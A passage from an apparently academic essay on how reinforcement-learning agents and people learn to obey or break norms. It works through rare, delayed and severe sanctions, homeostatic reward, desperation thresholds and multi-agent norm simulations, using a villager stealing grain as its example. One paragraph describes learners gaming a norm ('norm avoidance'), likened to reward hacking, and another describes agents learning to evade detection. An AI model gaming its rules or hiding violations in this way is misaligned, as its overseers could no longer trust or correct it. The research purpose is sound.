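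An earlier simulation shows how much small samples could matter for enforcement. In *Continuous punishment and the potential of gentle rule enforcement*, Erev, Ingram and colleagues (2010) had four simulated agents choose 200 times between obeying and breaking a rule. Breaking it saved them 2 points. The agents judged each option partly by its overall average and partly by a small sample of past outcomes that always included the latest one. The researchers kept the expected fine at 3 points, so breaking the rule lost the agents 1 point on average.

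When the enforcer detected 10% of violations and fined each of them 30 points, the agents broke the rule 54% of the time. With 30% detection and a fine of 10, they broke it 29% of the time, and with 90% detection and a fine of about 3.3, they broke it 11% of the time. These agents can forget a fine because a later sample may not include it, so rare fines don't reliably teach them to follow the rule. In these runs, the enforcer punished early violations until it ran out of punishments. When it spread its punishments evenly over time, better detection did not reduce violations.

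The 60% figure also depends on each villager learning only from his own thefts. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021) describes simulated agents that observe every sanction, whoever receives it. If a villager in the first village knew the outcomes of 50 thefts, ten by each of five neighbours, the chance that none of them had been sanctioned would be only 8%. Gossip may even lead him to overestimate the risk, because he hears about the thieves who got caught and not about the others.

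Rare sanctions also give newcomers less evidence that a norm exists. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) points out that a sanction is both evidence of a norm and a motive to comply with it. A newcomer who has taken ten sacks and met no disapproval has little reason to suspect that there is a norm.

### Delayed sanctions

A sanction that is certain to come may still have little effect if it comes late. A learner that discounts future reward multiplies it by γ for every step of delay, so a sanction that arrives after n steps deters only if

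γⁿ × p × s > b

Suppose that p is 1, s is 10 and γ is 0.9. At the moment of the theft, a sanction 25 steps away counts for 0.9²⁵ × 10 ≈ 0.7. The grain is worth 1, so the villager takes it, even though he knows the sanction will come and is ten times as large as his gain. The sanction would still deter him after a delay of 21 steps, but not after 22. To deter him with a delay of 25 steps, the neighbours would need a sanction of about 14.

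A lasting sanction can deter an agent even if it starts late. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) calculates how large a penalty must be when a learner that enters an unsafe state stays there and receives the same penalty at every step forever. If the villager's neighbours began to shun him after 25 steps and never stopped, with a penalty of only 2 per step, the total discounted to the moment of the theft would be about 1.4, which is enough to deter him.

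*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that there is always a finite penalty large enough to make the best policy avoid failure wherever possible. The size needed depends on the rewards, the discounting and how actions lead to later states. The proof assumes a deterministic setting where the penalty follows every failure, so it does not cover a village that catches one thief in 20. It also describes the best policy, which a learner may take a long time to find.

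Delay slows the search because the learner also has to work out which earlier action caused the punishment, a problem computer scientists call credit assignment. The figure of 0.7 applies to a villager who has already solved this problem. A villager who updates only on immediate reward would associate his neighbours' anger with whatever he was doing when they arrived, such as mending a fence, and the value he assigns to taking grain would stay high.

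The longer update rule, which includes estimated future reward, can in principle link the anger to the theft. But each update passes information back only one step. The first time, the villager learns that the moment just before the sanction is bad, and the next time he learns the same about the moment before that. Even if events follow the same order every time, he must go through the whole sequence about 25 times before his value for the theft itself begins to fall. A planner who understands why his neighbours are angry needs only one sanction to make the connection, although he may still discount it.

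Erev, Ingram and colleagues mention workers who go without ear protection even though noise will damage their hearing. No single unprotected day has a noticeable effect, so the workers have very little to learn from until the damage is done.

### When one sanction teaches too much

Severe sanctions can also produce the opposite error. Suppose that a theft is worth 1, that the sanction costs 30, and that the villager has a learning rate of 0.1. He has never been in trouble, so he values taking at 1. Then his neighbours catch him once:

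Q ← 1 + 0.1 × (1 − 30 − 1) = −2

He now values stealing at −2 and leaving the store alone at 0, so he stops stealing. But he learns about theft only by stealing, so the −2 stays the same even if enforcement changes. If the neighbours stop watching the store the following week, he may still comply for the rest of his life. If he sometimes tries an action at random, he will eventually find out that they have stopped, but he would need 11 unpunished thefts to raise the value of stealing above 0. If he steals on 1% of his visits, that would take about 1,100 visits.

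Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot-stove effect. Someone who has burned himself on a stove avoids it and so never discovers that it has gone cold. A learner that overrates an action finds its mistake by continuing to try it, but one that underrates the action stops trying it and so doesn't find out that it was wrong.

Learners can come to underestimate an action if they try it less often after a bad start, even if they don't avoid it completely, as Denrell (2024) showed in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. In his example, an option pays 0 on average, with gains and losses equally likely. Learners try it twice, then ten more times if the first two results averaged above 0, and only once more if they did not. An early average of +1 shrinks to 1/6 on average after ten more tries, but an early average of −1 shrinks only to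 −2/3 after one more. When the payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, the average belief is −0.14, and about 59% of learners end up underestimating the option.

Even ideal Bayesian learners, who allow correctly for the size of their sample, can show this bias. Their errors cancel out across the group, but Denrell proves that when payoffs and prior beliefs follow normal distributions, most of them still underestimate the option. In either case, the bias disappears as the number of tries grows, so it matters most for actions that people seldom take.

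When sanctions are rare and severe, most thefts go slightly well and a few go terribly, so the outcomes are not symmetrical as they are in Denrell's example. In the village where p is 0.05 and s is 30, the majority who have never been punished overestimate the value of theft, while those punished early think it much worse than its true average of −0.5. So the village could contain both confident thieves and people terrified of the store, even though they all face the same risk.

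This fear suits the owners of the grain, but it can spread to behaviour that nobody wanted to prevent. Erev, Ingram and colleagues give the example of a child who is punished heavily for a spelling mistake and learns to avoid writing. The villager may likewise stay away from the store during the winter distribution, when he has a right to be there. The effect can also work against the norm. If he once waited for the distribution and his family went hungry because the grain ran out, he may never wait again, and so never learn that waiting usually works.

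### Learning not to get caught

So far the villager has had no control over his chance of being detected. Usually he can influence it, so he may learn to avoid being seen rather than to avoid stealing.

Suppose a theft brings a reward of 1 and a sanction subtracts 10. If the neighbours catch half of all thefts by day but only one in 100 by night, stealing brings −4 on average by day and 0.9 by night. Two villagers who face these same sanctions can learn different behaviour. One who stores separate values for day and night will learn to rob the store only at night. One who doesn't distinguish them, and has stolen equally often at both times, will learn an average value of −1.55 and stop stealing.

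Concealment can also be an action with a cost of its own, such as the trouble of making a false key. It is worth the cost c if

c < (p − p′) × s

where p′ is the chance of detection with concealment. If the key cuts that chance from 0.3 to 0.02, it saves the villager 2.8 per theft when the sanction is 10 and 5.6 when the sanction is 20. A harsher sanction makes theft less attractive, but it also makes hiding more valuable to those who still steal. Both calculations assume that the only penalty comes from other people, and not from the villager's own dislike of theft.

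A learner can also escape a sanction without hiding anything. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) uses the term "norm avoidance" for learners that game a norm instead of complying with it as its designer expected. He compares this to reward hacking, in which a learner collects reward by exploiting a flaw in how someone defined it. In some of his test settings, the learner itself brings about the condition that cancels the norm. Suppose the village allows a household whose own grain has spoiled to take some from the store early. A villager who learns that spoiled grain gets him early access may start leaving his bin out in the rain. He follows the letter of the norm and nobody punishes him, but the store still empties.

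Penalising one kind of misconduct may also shift people to another. In *Reliance on small samples and the value of taxing reckless behaviors*, Yakobi, Cohen and colleagues (2020) gave participants a safe option and two risky ones, and taxed the more attractive risky option. A moderate tax made people choose more safely, but a high tax made them choose less safely, possibly because it pushed some of them towards the other risky option. Similarly, a village that punishes theft from the store very harshly might have more grain stolen from its fields.

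### Copying violators who prosper

A villager may also learn to steal from his neighbours' success. In the simplest case, he updates his value for taking as though their rewards were his own:

Q ← Q + α(r of the neighbour − Q)

If an agent sees everything that happens to other agents, their outcomes add to its own experience and correct the errors that come from small samples. In the simulations by Erev, Ingram and colleagues, learning from other agents' outcomes strengthened the effect of early punishment when the detection rate was above 0.3 and the enforcer could punish often enough.

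But the villager may see only part of what happens, or pay attention only to the people who are doing best. Suppose that in the village with rare, severe sanctions, five neighbours have each stolen ten times. They have lost 5 each on average, but there is a 99% chance that at least one of them has never been sanctioned and is now ten sacks richer. A villager who imitates whoever has the fullest larder will then take up a practice that usually ends in a loss. A villager who considered all 50 thefts would very probably have learned not to steal from the store.

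A similar mistake can occur when gains are easier to see than sanctions. Everyone in a village can see that a man's larder is full, but few may notice that he no longer gets help with his roof. If the village expels the thieves it catches, the only thieves left to copy are the ones it didn't catch.

This argument depends on people copying success in particular, not just whatever others do. *Learning how to behave* (Hertz, 2021) provides evidence for the simpler kind of copying. In the study, 276 people each played an online game with three programs, in which the four players moved around a grid collecting stars. Instead of moving, a player could zap another player, which in some versions of the game put the victim out of play for three turns and in others gave the victim a small bonus. People zapped more when the programs did. Such imitation could spread a violation that has no visible benefit,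 as with the littered floor in the parking garage.

### Habits from another group

A newcomer can break a norm because of values he learned elsewhere. Suppose he comes from a village where everyone may take grain freely, so he values taking at 1. In his new village, every theft brings a sanction of 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, he will steal four times before his value for taking falls below 0, even though the sanctions are certain and immediate. If they come only half the time, he will probably take longer.

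This assumes that he acts from habit and that the new store looks enough like the old one for him to apply the same value.

After 70 turns of Hertz's game, players met three new programs with a different norm. Most groups of players adjusted their behaviour, but those who had started among harmful zappers kept zapping at about the same rate when they joined a group that did not zap. Players who moved from a peaceful group to a harmful one did change their behaviour.

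Hertz explains this partly by what people notice. He fitted a learning model in which players estimate how likely the others are to zap. In the harmful version of the game, the average learning rate was 0.41 after seeing a zap but only 0.12 after seeing someone pass up the chance. A player who thought the chance of a zap was 10% would need to see two zaps to raise that estimate above 50%, while one who started at 90% would need to see a player hold back five times to lower it below 50%. Newcomers have little to observe when others hold back, so a norm against harm is harder to learn from other people's behaviour than a norm of harm.

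The players who kept zapping may therefore have been acting on an outdated prediction about the group rather than out of habit. Telling them that the new group was peaceful would have helped to distinguish between these explanations. The game was also short and unfamiliar. Players were not paid for collecting stars, and the only sanction for zapping was whatever other players might do in return, so the game cannot show how long a harmful practice would last in a group that punished it.

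## How need and danger change the value of compliance

A sack of grain is worth more to a villager who has not eaten for three days than to one who has just finished dinner. If the grain becomes more valuable while the sanction for theft stays the same, stealing may become the better choice, even for a villager who has learned to leave the store alone. Two formal models describe this change differently. In one, food becomes steadily more rewarding as hunger grows. In the other, the choice depends on whether the agent has enough to live on. The models differ on whether a harsher sanction would stop a starving thief.

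### Reward as the relief of a need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from the body's need to keep itself stable. Each quantity that the body regulates, such as glucose or temperature, has an ideal level, the set point. The drive measures how far the body is from its set points, and the reward from an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

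r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Here D is the drive, H is the present state of the body, and K is the change that the outcome makes to it.

Suppose that a villager needs only food, and that his drive is the square of the gap between his food level and a set point of 10. A stolen meal adds 2 to his level. If the gap is g, the meal is worth

g² − (g − 2)² = 4g − 4

Suppose the expected sanction is a loss of 10. He complies at level 8, where the gap is 2 and the meal is worth 4, but steals at level 2, where the gap is 8 and the meal is worth 28. He switches at a gap of 3.5, where the meal is worth 10.

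The villager at level 2 knows the norm as well as he did at level 8 and expects the same sanction. Only his hunger has changed, so his theft is an override. Three stolen meals, worth 28, 20 and 12, bring him back to level 8. He then stops on his own, because a fourth would be worth only 4.

Being able to earn food can prevent the override, even if work provides less food than theft. If a day's work raises his level by 1, it is worth 2g − 1, while theft is worth 4g − 14 after the sanction. Theft is then the better choice only when the gap g exceeds 6.5, so at level 5, where he would otherwise steal, he works.

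Keramati and Gutkin's model includes a part of reward, T, that does not depend on need. They used it to explain why people keep eating very tasty food when they are full. They did not model sanctions, but a sanction can be added as a negative T. They show that when the drive is a squared gap, T has the same effect as moving the set point by T/2K. With T at −10 and K at 2, the villager values stolen food as though his set point were 7.5, while his set point for other food stays at 10.

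This assumes that he minds his neighbours' anger equally, however hungry he is. A starving man might care less about it, or more if he depends on them for his next meal. Keramati and Gutkin say that extending their theory to social rewards, which have no bodily set point, remains a key challenge.

They also prove that an agent that maximises its total discounted reward will keep its body as close as it can to the set point over time. The total equals the drive at the start minus (1 − γ) times the discounted sum of all later drives, so more reward means less deviation. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the second term disappears, so a villager who starves for a month and then eats his fill would collect the same total as one who eats today, and would have no reason to hurry. Once a sanction is added, maximising reward no longer keeps the body as close as possible to the set point, because the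 villager puts up with some hunger to avoid his neighbours' anger.

In the general form of the drive, a strong need for one thing can also reduce the reward for another. For example, suppose the drive is the square root of a sum, the hunger gap to the fourth power plus the thirst gap to the fourth power. Cutting the hunger gap from 4 to 2 is then worth 12 to a villager who is not thirsty, but only about 6 to one whose thirst gap is 4. The thirsty villager is therefore less tempted by the grain store than he would be if he were only hungry.

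### Stealing for someone else

A father's own food level does not fall when his children go hungry, so the model needs an addition to explain why he steals for them. It could count part of their need as his own. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), learning agents kept a partner fed when their own drive rose with the partner's, but not when they only saw the partner's hunger.

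Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, built a simpler version in which an agent with one item of food could eat it or pass it to a hungrier partner. The agent added the partner's shortfall, multiplied by a weight λ, to its own. It ate the food when λ was below about 0.91 and passed it on above that, and this threshold can be calculated exactly.

In the village, a father at level 8 with a child at level 2 would value a stolen meal for the child at 28λ, so he would steal if λ were more than about 0.36. Because he is already well fed, giving him dinner would not stop him, but feeding the child would.

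However, an agent that cares about another's need does not always help. In a second task, Sanyal's agent had to fetch the food and carry it along a corridor. It helped at every tested weight from 0.25 up when living costs were low, but never when they were medium or high, even at a weight of 1. An observer who saw only that the agent kept its food could not have told whether it was indifferent or too hard pressed to help.

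### The desperation threshold

So far, the cost of the sanction has not depended on hunger. But the neighbours might punish a thief by taking food from him. Suppose that a theft gains the villager 2 units half the time, and that the other half his neighbours catch him and take 2 units from his larder. His expected reward is

½(4g − 4) − ½(4g + 4) = −4

Hunger makes the possible gain from stealing more valuable, but it makes the possible loss more painful by the same amount, so he never steals, however hungry he is. Keramati and Gutkin consider this aversion to risk a strength of the model, since a large deviation from the set point may be fatal. When they gave a simulated agent two options with the same average payoff, it learned to prefer the more certain one.

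Under the squared drive, each further unit of food a starving villager loses hurts more than the last, however hungry the villager already is. De Courson and Nettle (2021), in *Why do inequality and deprivation produce high crime and low trust?*, instead assume a desperation threshold, a level of resources below which an agent cannot meet its basic needs. In their model, falling below the threshold is disastrous, but how far below matters much less.

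Suppose an agent needs 2 units of food by tonight to survive. Honest work always yields 1 unit. Theft yields 3 units with probability 0.6, but otherwise the agent gains nothing and loses any food it already had.

- Holding 0, an agent that works ends the day with 1 unit and dies. If it steals, it has a 60% chance of ending with 3 and living.
- Holding 1, an agent that works ends with 2 units and is certain to live. If it steals, it has a 40% chance of losing everything and dying.

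The first agent can survive only by stealing. If it were given one unit, it would be in the second agent's position, where working is the only safe choice.

An agent that wanted as much food as possible on average would steal in both cases. If it started with 1 unit, it would end with an average of 2.4 by stealing and 2 by working. The threshold therefore makes an agent just above destitution more careful than the average payoff would justify, and a destitute agent less careful. Even if theft succeeded only one time in ten and yielded 0.3 units on average, much less than work, it would still be the only action that might keep the destitute agent alive.

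In *Explaining the paradoxical effects of poverty on decision making*, De Courson, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2025) use rent as an example. A tenant who pays 90% of her rent can still lose her home, so the last few dollars matter far more than the ones before them. They predict that people who can only just meet their needs will avoid risks, while people who cannot meet them will take risks.

### Why harsher sanctions lose force

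Suppose the village doubles the sanction for theft, so that a thief it catches owes another 5 units of food. This doesn't change the choice for the agent holding 0 units. It will be dead by tonight if it works, while stealing still gives it a 60% chance of living. If the theft fails, the agent will die before the village can collect the extra food.

Better detection lowers the agent's chance of surviving by theft. But even if the village caught nine thefts in ten instead of four, the agent would still have a 10% chance of surviving if it stole and no chance if it worked.

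The argument depends on starvation being about as bad as things can get. In his doctoral thesis, *The desperation threshold*, Du Buisson de Courson (2026) calls this the assumption of a "rock bottom" and says the model cannot produce risk taking below the threshold without it. If the agent values survival at 100 and starvation at 0, a sanction more than 150 worse than starvation would deter it from stealing, since 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 150 = 0. A village might impose such a sanction by punishing the thief's family.

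An internalised dislike of stealing does not depend on being caught or on having anything left to lose, so it can still have some deterrent effect below the threshold, where external sanctions have lost most of their force.

### What the threshold model assumes and finds

De Courson and Nettle's agents choose among three actions at each step:

- Foraging alone costs 1 unit and returns 1.
- Cooperating costs 1 unit and returns 1.2, unless someone in the group exploits the others, in which case it returns nothing.
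- Exploiting a group gains 5 units with probability 2/3 and loses 10 with probability 1/3, so it gains nothing on average.

The threshold is at 0, and an agent below it loses 5 units of fitness at every step. Fitness also rises with resources, so punishment still lowers a desperate agent's fitness. The researchers worked backwards from a final step to find the best action for each level of resources and each level of trustworthiness in the population. Their agents do not learn, and the model includes punishment by a central institution but not disapproval. The results show when a punished theft is worth attempting, but not how an agent comes to weigh it against a norm.

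Below a critical level of resources, usually close to the threshold, exploiting is always the best action. This remained largely true when De Courson and Nettle raised the punishment from 10 to 15 and 20, although exploiting then lost resources on average. Raising the probability of punishment to 9/10 had a modest effect, in that agents close to the threshold then did better to gamble on cooperating, but the most destitute still did best to exploit.

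When punishment was so weak or so rare that exploiting others brought a net gain on average, both poor and rich agents did it. The rich could absorb the loss if they were punished. Only agents with intermediate resources held back, because a punishment could push them below the threshold.

The researchers also simulated populations of 500 agents that followed these best policies. When resources averaged 5.5 with a standard deviation of 3, few agents exploited at the start. The others trusted each other enough to cooperate, everyone grew richer, and the exploiters eventually rose above the threshold and began cooperating too. When the standard deviation was 4 instead, early exploitation destroyed trust, the better-off withdrew to forage alone, and the poor kept trying to exploit them. In populations near the boundary between the two outcomes, punishments of 20 or 25 made the loss of trust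 more likely, because an agent that tried exploiting once and failed became so poor that it had to keep trying.

The agents in these simulations have no kin, friends or reputations. In a real village, a man who is about to starve might borrow from his brother, and a known thief might be unable to borrow from anyone. Either could change the point at which theft becomes worthwhile. *Why is violence high and persistent in deprived communities?* extends the model by letting agents use violence to look tough and so avoid becoming victims. Desperation then leads to violence as well as theft.

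Du Buisson de Courson complains that about a hundred papers have cited the 2021 model, mostly to claim that inequality does produce crime, although he says the model shows only that this conclusion follows from its assumptions. In the experiments in *Desperation and inequality increase stealing*, people below a threshold did steal more, but the evidence tended to count against the prediction that the size of the punishment doesn't affect them.

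### Penalty, constraint and ranking

In both worked examples, a strong enough need can outweigh the norm because the agent treats breaking the norm as just one more penalty. Other ways of building a norm into an agent lead to different behaviour in an emergency.

A penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the agent's reward when it violates a norm. A constraint removes the violation from the available actions, so the agent never commits it, even to save its life. A ranking puts the agent's goals in order, and the agent considers a lower goal only to choose between actions that serve the higher one equally well. If survival ranks first, the agent takes whatever action gives it the best chance of living and follows the norm only when doing so doesn't reduce that chance.

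Suppose survival is worth 100 and the penalty for theft is 10. The agent with the penalty steals when theft raises its chance of survival by more than 10 percentage points. The table compares the three agents in four situations.

| Situation | Penalty of 10 | Constraint | Survival first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding 0: theft raises the chance of survival from 0% to 60% | Steals | Complies and dies | Steals |
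| Holding 0: theft raises it from 0% to 5% | Complies and dies | Complies and dies | Steals |
| Holding 1: theft lowers it from 100% to 60% | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| Well supplied: theft raises it from 98% to 99% | Complies | Complies | Steals |

A large penalty is easy to mistake for a constraint. In the homeostatic example, a meal is worth at most 36, when the food level is 0. A villager whose penalty for stealing is 40 would never steal a meal, however hungry he became. He might still steal a larger amount of food, because raising his level from 0 to 5 would be worth 100 − 25 = 75, more than the penalty. Someone who had only seen him refuse single meals could easily conclude that he would never steal.

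Penalties can also vary in size to reflect how serious each norm is. A villager might steal bread to save his life but refuse to kill for it, because killing carries a much larger penalty. A constraint can make the same distinction only by forbidding killing and leaving theft to some other rule. An agent that puts survival first would kill its neighbour if that gave it a slightly better chance of surviving than stealing from him.

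Constraints have a different weakness, because sometimes every available action breaks a norm. A father may have to either rob a store or fail in his duty to feed his children. If both norms are constraints, no action is permitted. A ranking with the norms at the top would let him choose the smaller violation. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) describe algorithms for such rankings in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. The learner maximises the first reward and then, among the policies that do this, maximises the second. The authors prove that the algorithms converge to the best policy under the ranking and use them to impose safety constraints. An agent that learned to put the norm against stealing first would still starve if that were the only way to comply.

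The last row of the table gives the main objection to putting survival first. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), which derives rankings from axioms about preferences, points out that a tiny gain in the first priority outweighs any gain in the second. Almost everything a person does slightly affects their chance of survival, so a norm ranked second would hardly ever affect what they do.

Giving the agent a cut-off for safety helps. Du Buisson de Courson describes a 1971 model by the economist Roumasset in which Filipino farmers first try to stay above a disaster level. Once the probability of falling below it is very small, they maximise their average harvest. An agent that counted itself safe at a 95% chance of survival would steal in the first two rows of the table and comply in the fourth. Its behaviour would also change abruptly at the cut-off, since it would steal to raise its chance of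 survival from 94% to 95% but not from 95% to 99%.

Rankings with cut-offs are hard to learn. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, report that earlier methods lacked theoretical guarantees and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The usual update rule is based on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state by the values of the states that follow it, and this equation does not apply to these problems. Tercan and Prabhu propose fixes that work better in many cases. Whether survival ought to come first is a moral question that these findings do not settle.

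### Learning the trade-off before the emergency

The villager who steals at level 2 knows that a meal at that level is worth 28. If he acts from habit, he can only have learned this by being that hungry before.

Agents that learn to keep their internal state near a set point seldom experience extremes. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that began 30 units from its set point with no prior knowledge and moved one unit up or down at each step. In a million steps, it was never more than 40 units away. Long runs of steps in the same direction are unlikely, and each step away from the set point acts as a punishment that makes the agent less likely to repeat it. The agent therefore doesn't have to learn by experience that a fatal body temperature is bad, but it also has no stored values for extreme states.

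A villager who has eaten well all his life would be in the same position in his first famine. If he treats hunger as irrelevant to the store, he will apply the low value he learned when he was fed, and he may starve next to the grain. If he treats starvation as a new state, he has no learned values to guide him and may choose at random.

He could instead adjust the values he learned when he was fed. Keramati and Gutkin describe a theory called incentive salience, in which an animal multiplies a stored value by a factor that reflects its present need. A meal is worth 7 times as much at level 2 as at level 8. But if the villager has stored only the overall value of theft at level 8, which is 4 − 10 = −6, multiplying by 7 gives −42, and hunger makes him less likely to steal. He gets the right answer, 7 × 4 − 10 = 18, only if he has stored the food and the sanction separately and can multiply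 the food alone. A learner that stores a single number for each action lacks the information to make this adjustment.

Learning from experience at a desperation threshold is harder still, because an agent that makes the wrong choice dies. A villager who works when he should have stolen never updates his values, and neither does one who steals and fails. Those who survive by theft have only seen their own thefts succeed. A programmer can restart a simulated agent after each death so that it learns from thousands of them, but a person has to learn from other people's disasters or work out the consequences beforehand.

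A planner can judge food by the body's present or expected state, so it can find the right action in a famine it has never experienced. But it still has to know what food is worth to a starving body. A well-fed villager may underestimate what he would do for a meal, just as the rats at the lever may not have known how little they would enjoy pellets on a full stomach.

Foresight also lets an agent act before the need arises. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which animals received a signal before each injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. When the experimenters gave the signal without the alcohol, the animals' temperature rose above normal, so they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Similarly, a villager who has learned that an early frost means a hungry winter might rob the store in autumn although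 he has just eaten, and an onlooker could mistake this for greed.

An agent with nothing might also start saving, and then it would not need to steal. Suppose it has two days instead of one before it must have 2 units. If it works on both days, it will have them. But an agent that looks only one day ahead sees that it will survive today whether it works or rests, so it may rest, and tomorrow theft will be its only way to survive.

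## Simulations of agents that learn norms from each other

So far, the villager has faced neighbours who punish theft with fixed probability and severity. But the neighbours learn from experience too. Punishing a thief takes effort and may start a quarrel, so a neighbour who gains nothing from it may learn to ignore theft, which makes stealing less risky for any thief. Since 2014, researchers have built simulations in which agents learn whether to break a norm, whether to enforce it, or what the norm is. In each simulation, the agents learn some of these things and the designers fix the rest.

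### Why punishers keep punishing

Suppose the thief gains 1 and the owner loses 1 from each theft, and the thief loses 3 and the owner 0.5 from each punishment. Once a theft has happened, the owner loses nothing more if she ignores it and 0.5 if she punishes it. An owner who learns only from immediate results will stop punishing, and the thief will learn that he can safely steal from her. If he steals at each of 100 meetings, she loses 100. If she had punished every theft and he had given up after four, she would have lost 4 × 1.5 = 6. Punishing leaves the owner better off because it teaches the thief to stop stealing, but that benefit comes later, and by then her losses from punishing may have taught her to stop doing it.

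MacGlashan, Littman and Cushman (2014), in *Flexible theft and resolute punishment*, simulated how evolution might deal with this problem. Their agents learned by Q-learning, a common algorithm based on the longer update rule that includes estimated future reward. The agents reproduced in proportion to the objective rewards they collected, but each learned from a subjective reward, which evolved over the generations. An agent could therefore start out with a positive subjective reward for punishing thieves, or a negative one for stealing.

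The agents typically evolved a bias towards punishing thieves that was too strong for them to unlearn. They also evolved a bias against stealing, but it was weak enough for experience to overcome quickly. In the example above, an owner who inherits a satisfaction worth 1 from punishing gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 each time, which is better than the 0 she gets from ignoring the theft, so she never learns to stop. A thief who inherits a dislike of stealing worth 0.3 gets 0.7 from an unpunished theft and −2.3 from a punished one. He can learn to rob only the owners who never punish, as the simulated thieves did.

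Stubborn punishment benefits an owner only if thieves learn from it. If a thief steals whatever happens, an owner who always punishes him loses 150 over 100 meetings, compared with 100 if she does nothing. A thief could also gain by being stubborn, because an owner who learns from her losses would eventually stop punishing him. Morris, MacGlashan, Littman and Cushman studied this contest in *Evolution of flexibility and rigidity in retaliatory punishment* (2017), using evolutionary analysis, learning simulations and an experiment with people. They concluded that the balance between flexible and rigid behaviour depends on the learning dynamics of the game, and therefore on how each side's learning affects the other's.

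In an experiment with people, MacGlashan and colleagues found qualitatively the same pattern as in their simulation: participants were flexible about stealing but resolute about punishing theft. Participants may have learned in ordinary life that it is worth standing up to someone who takes their things, and brought that value into the laboratory, as they may do with generosity. The result therefore does not show that people inherit a taste for punishing thieves.

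### Taboos on poisonous and harmless berries

Punishment can also benefit the agents being punished, by teaching them to avoid actions that harm them only later. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) had eight agents forage for berries, including a poisonous kind. The poison took effect after a delay, which made it hard for the agents to learn which berry had harmed them. They learned to avoid the poisonous berry better when eating it was taboo, meaning that other agents punished those who ate it. A punishment soon after eating is much easier to connect with the berry than a later illness.

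The researchers then added a second taboo, on a harmless berry. The agents' overall returns improved further, even though the agents now had less to eat and more to be punished for.

A second taboo helped the group learn to avoid the poison sooner because it produced more violations, which gave agents more practice at punishing. The agents had to learn to punish first, since an agent has little reason to comply until others punish violations reliably. Punishing takes practice because an agent must recognise a violator, approach it and aim. Suppose an agent must meet 500 violators before it punishes reliably. If it meets one every 100 steps, it needs 50,000 steps. If a second taboo doubles the number of violators it meets, it needs 25,000.

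The benefit therefore depends on agents needing repetition to learn how to enforce rules. People who can explain a taboo to each other may need much less practice. The simulation thus gives one possible reason why pointless rules survive, but it is weaker evidence that human societies need them.

### How an arbitrary norm takes hold

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, first released in 2021 and published in 2023, the agents work out among themselves which berries are taboo, whereas Köster and colleagues decided this in advance. Each agent has a neural network classifier that predicts whether the group would disapprove of what another agent is doing. The classifier learns from every sanction in the group and from every time an agent could have punished another but did not, which counts as approval.

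The agent receives a bonus for punishing when its classifier predicts disapproval, and a penalty twice as large for punishing when the classifier does not. It receives no such bonus for obeying, and learns to obey only because other agents punish it when it disobeys. The designers therefore build in the motive to enforce whatever the group enforces, but the agent has to learn what the norm is and to comply with it.

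In one of the two games, agents eat red, green and blue berries and can replant any patch in a colour of their choice. Berries of a colour grow faster the larger that colour's share of the field, so the group does best if everyone plants the same one. But half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half get twice as much from green. Planting also takes time that an agent could spend eating. Each agent takes on the colour that it last planted, and may turn grey when it eats, so the others can see who has been planting and which colour. Agents can zap each other with a beam. One zap freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it. A second zap while the mark lasts removes the target for 25 steps and reduces its reward by 10.

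The researchers ran this game 20 times. On average, agents with classifiers filled more than half the field with a single colour and collected more reward than agents without them, even after subtracting the reward they lost by being punished. Agents with classifiers zapped each other about as often as agents without them in this game, and more often in the second game, where agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up. Agents without classifiers often zapped each other to get at a berry first. The classifiers changed how agents used the beam, so that planting the dominant colour became a way to avoid being zapped.

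Some groups settled on blue, which none of the agents prefers. If a few agents happen to plant blue early and zap those who don't plant, the classifiers learn this pattern and the agents punish accordingly, which strengthens the pattern. The researchers call this a bandwagon effect.

A rough calculation suggests why a blue norm can last. Suppose a patch grows in proportion to its colour's share of the field, and agents eat whatever ripens. A red field gives half the agents 2 per berry and the other half 1, for an average of 1.5, while a blue field averages 1. A field divided equally among the three colours grows a third as fast and its berries average 4/3, so it yields about 0.44 in the same time. The blue norm is worse than a red or green one but more than twice as good as having no norm. An agent that replants a single patch in red gets a slow-growing berry and a greater risk of being zapped,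 so it has little reason to start a change that would benefit everyone.

The researchers used the pollution game to test which parts of the design mattered. Agents that learned only from sanctions they saw for themselves did better than agents without classifiers, but not as well as agents that learned from every sanction. When the bonus and penalty for punishing were both smaller than the reward for an apple, an agent could gain by zapping an innocent rival to take its apple, and the group's returns fell slightly.

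The largest problem was that when the classifiers kept learning throughout the run, the group's reward rose sharply and then fell. The researchers are not certain why, but one possibility is that once agents stop planting the wrong colour or cleaning the wrong pollution, nobody punishes it any more, so the classifiers forget that it was forbidden and the behaviour returns. The researchers avoided this by stopping the classifiers from learning after 50 million steps. A village can't stop its members from learning in this way, and if everyone obeys a norm for long enough, its children may grow up without ever seeing anyone enforce it.

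### Inferring a rule from what others pass up

An agent could learn such a norm without sanctions by noticing what other agents refrain from doing. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) describes agents that do this. Each assumes that the others pursue their own interests but follow a shared set of norms, so when another agent passes up something it would probably want, the observer treats that as evidence of a norm.

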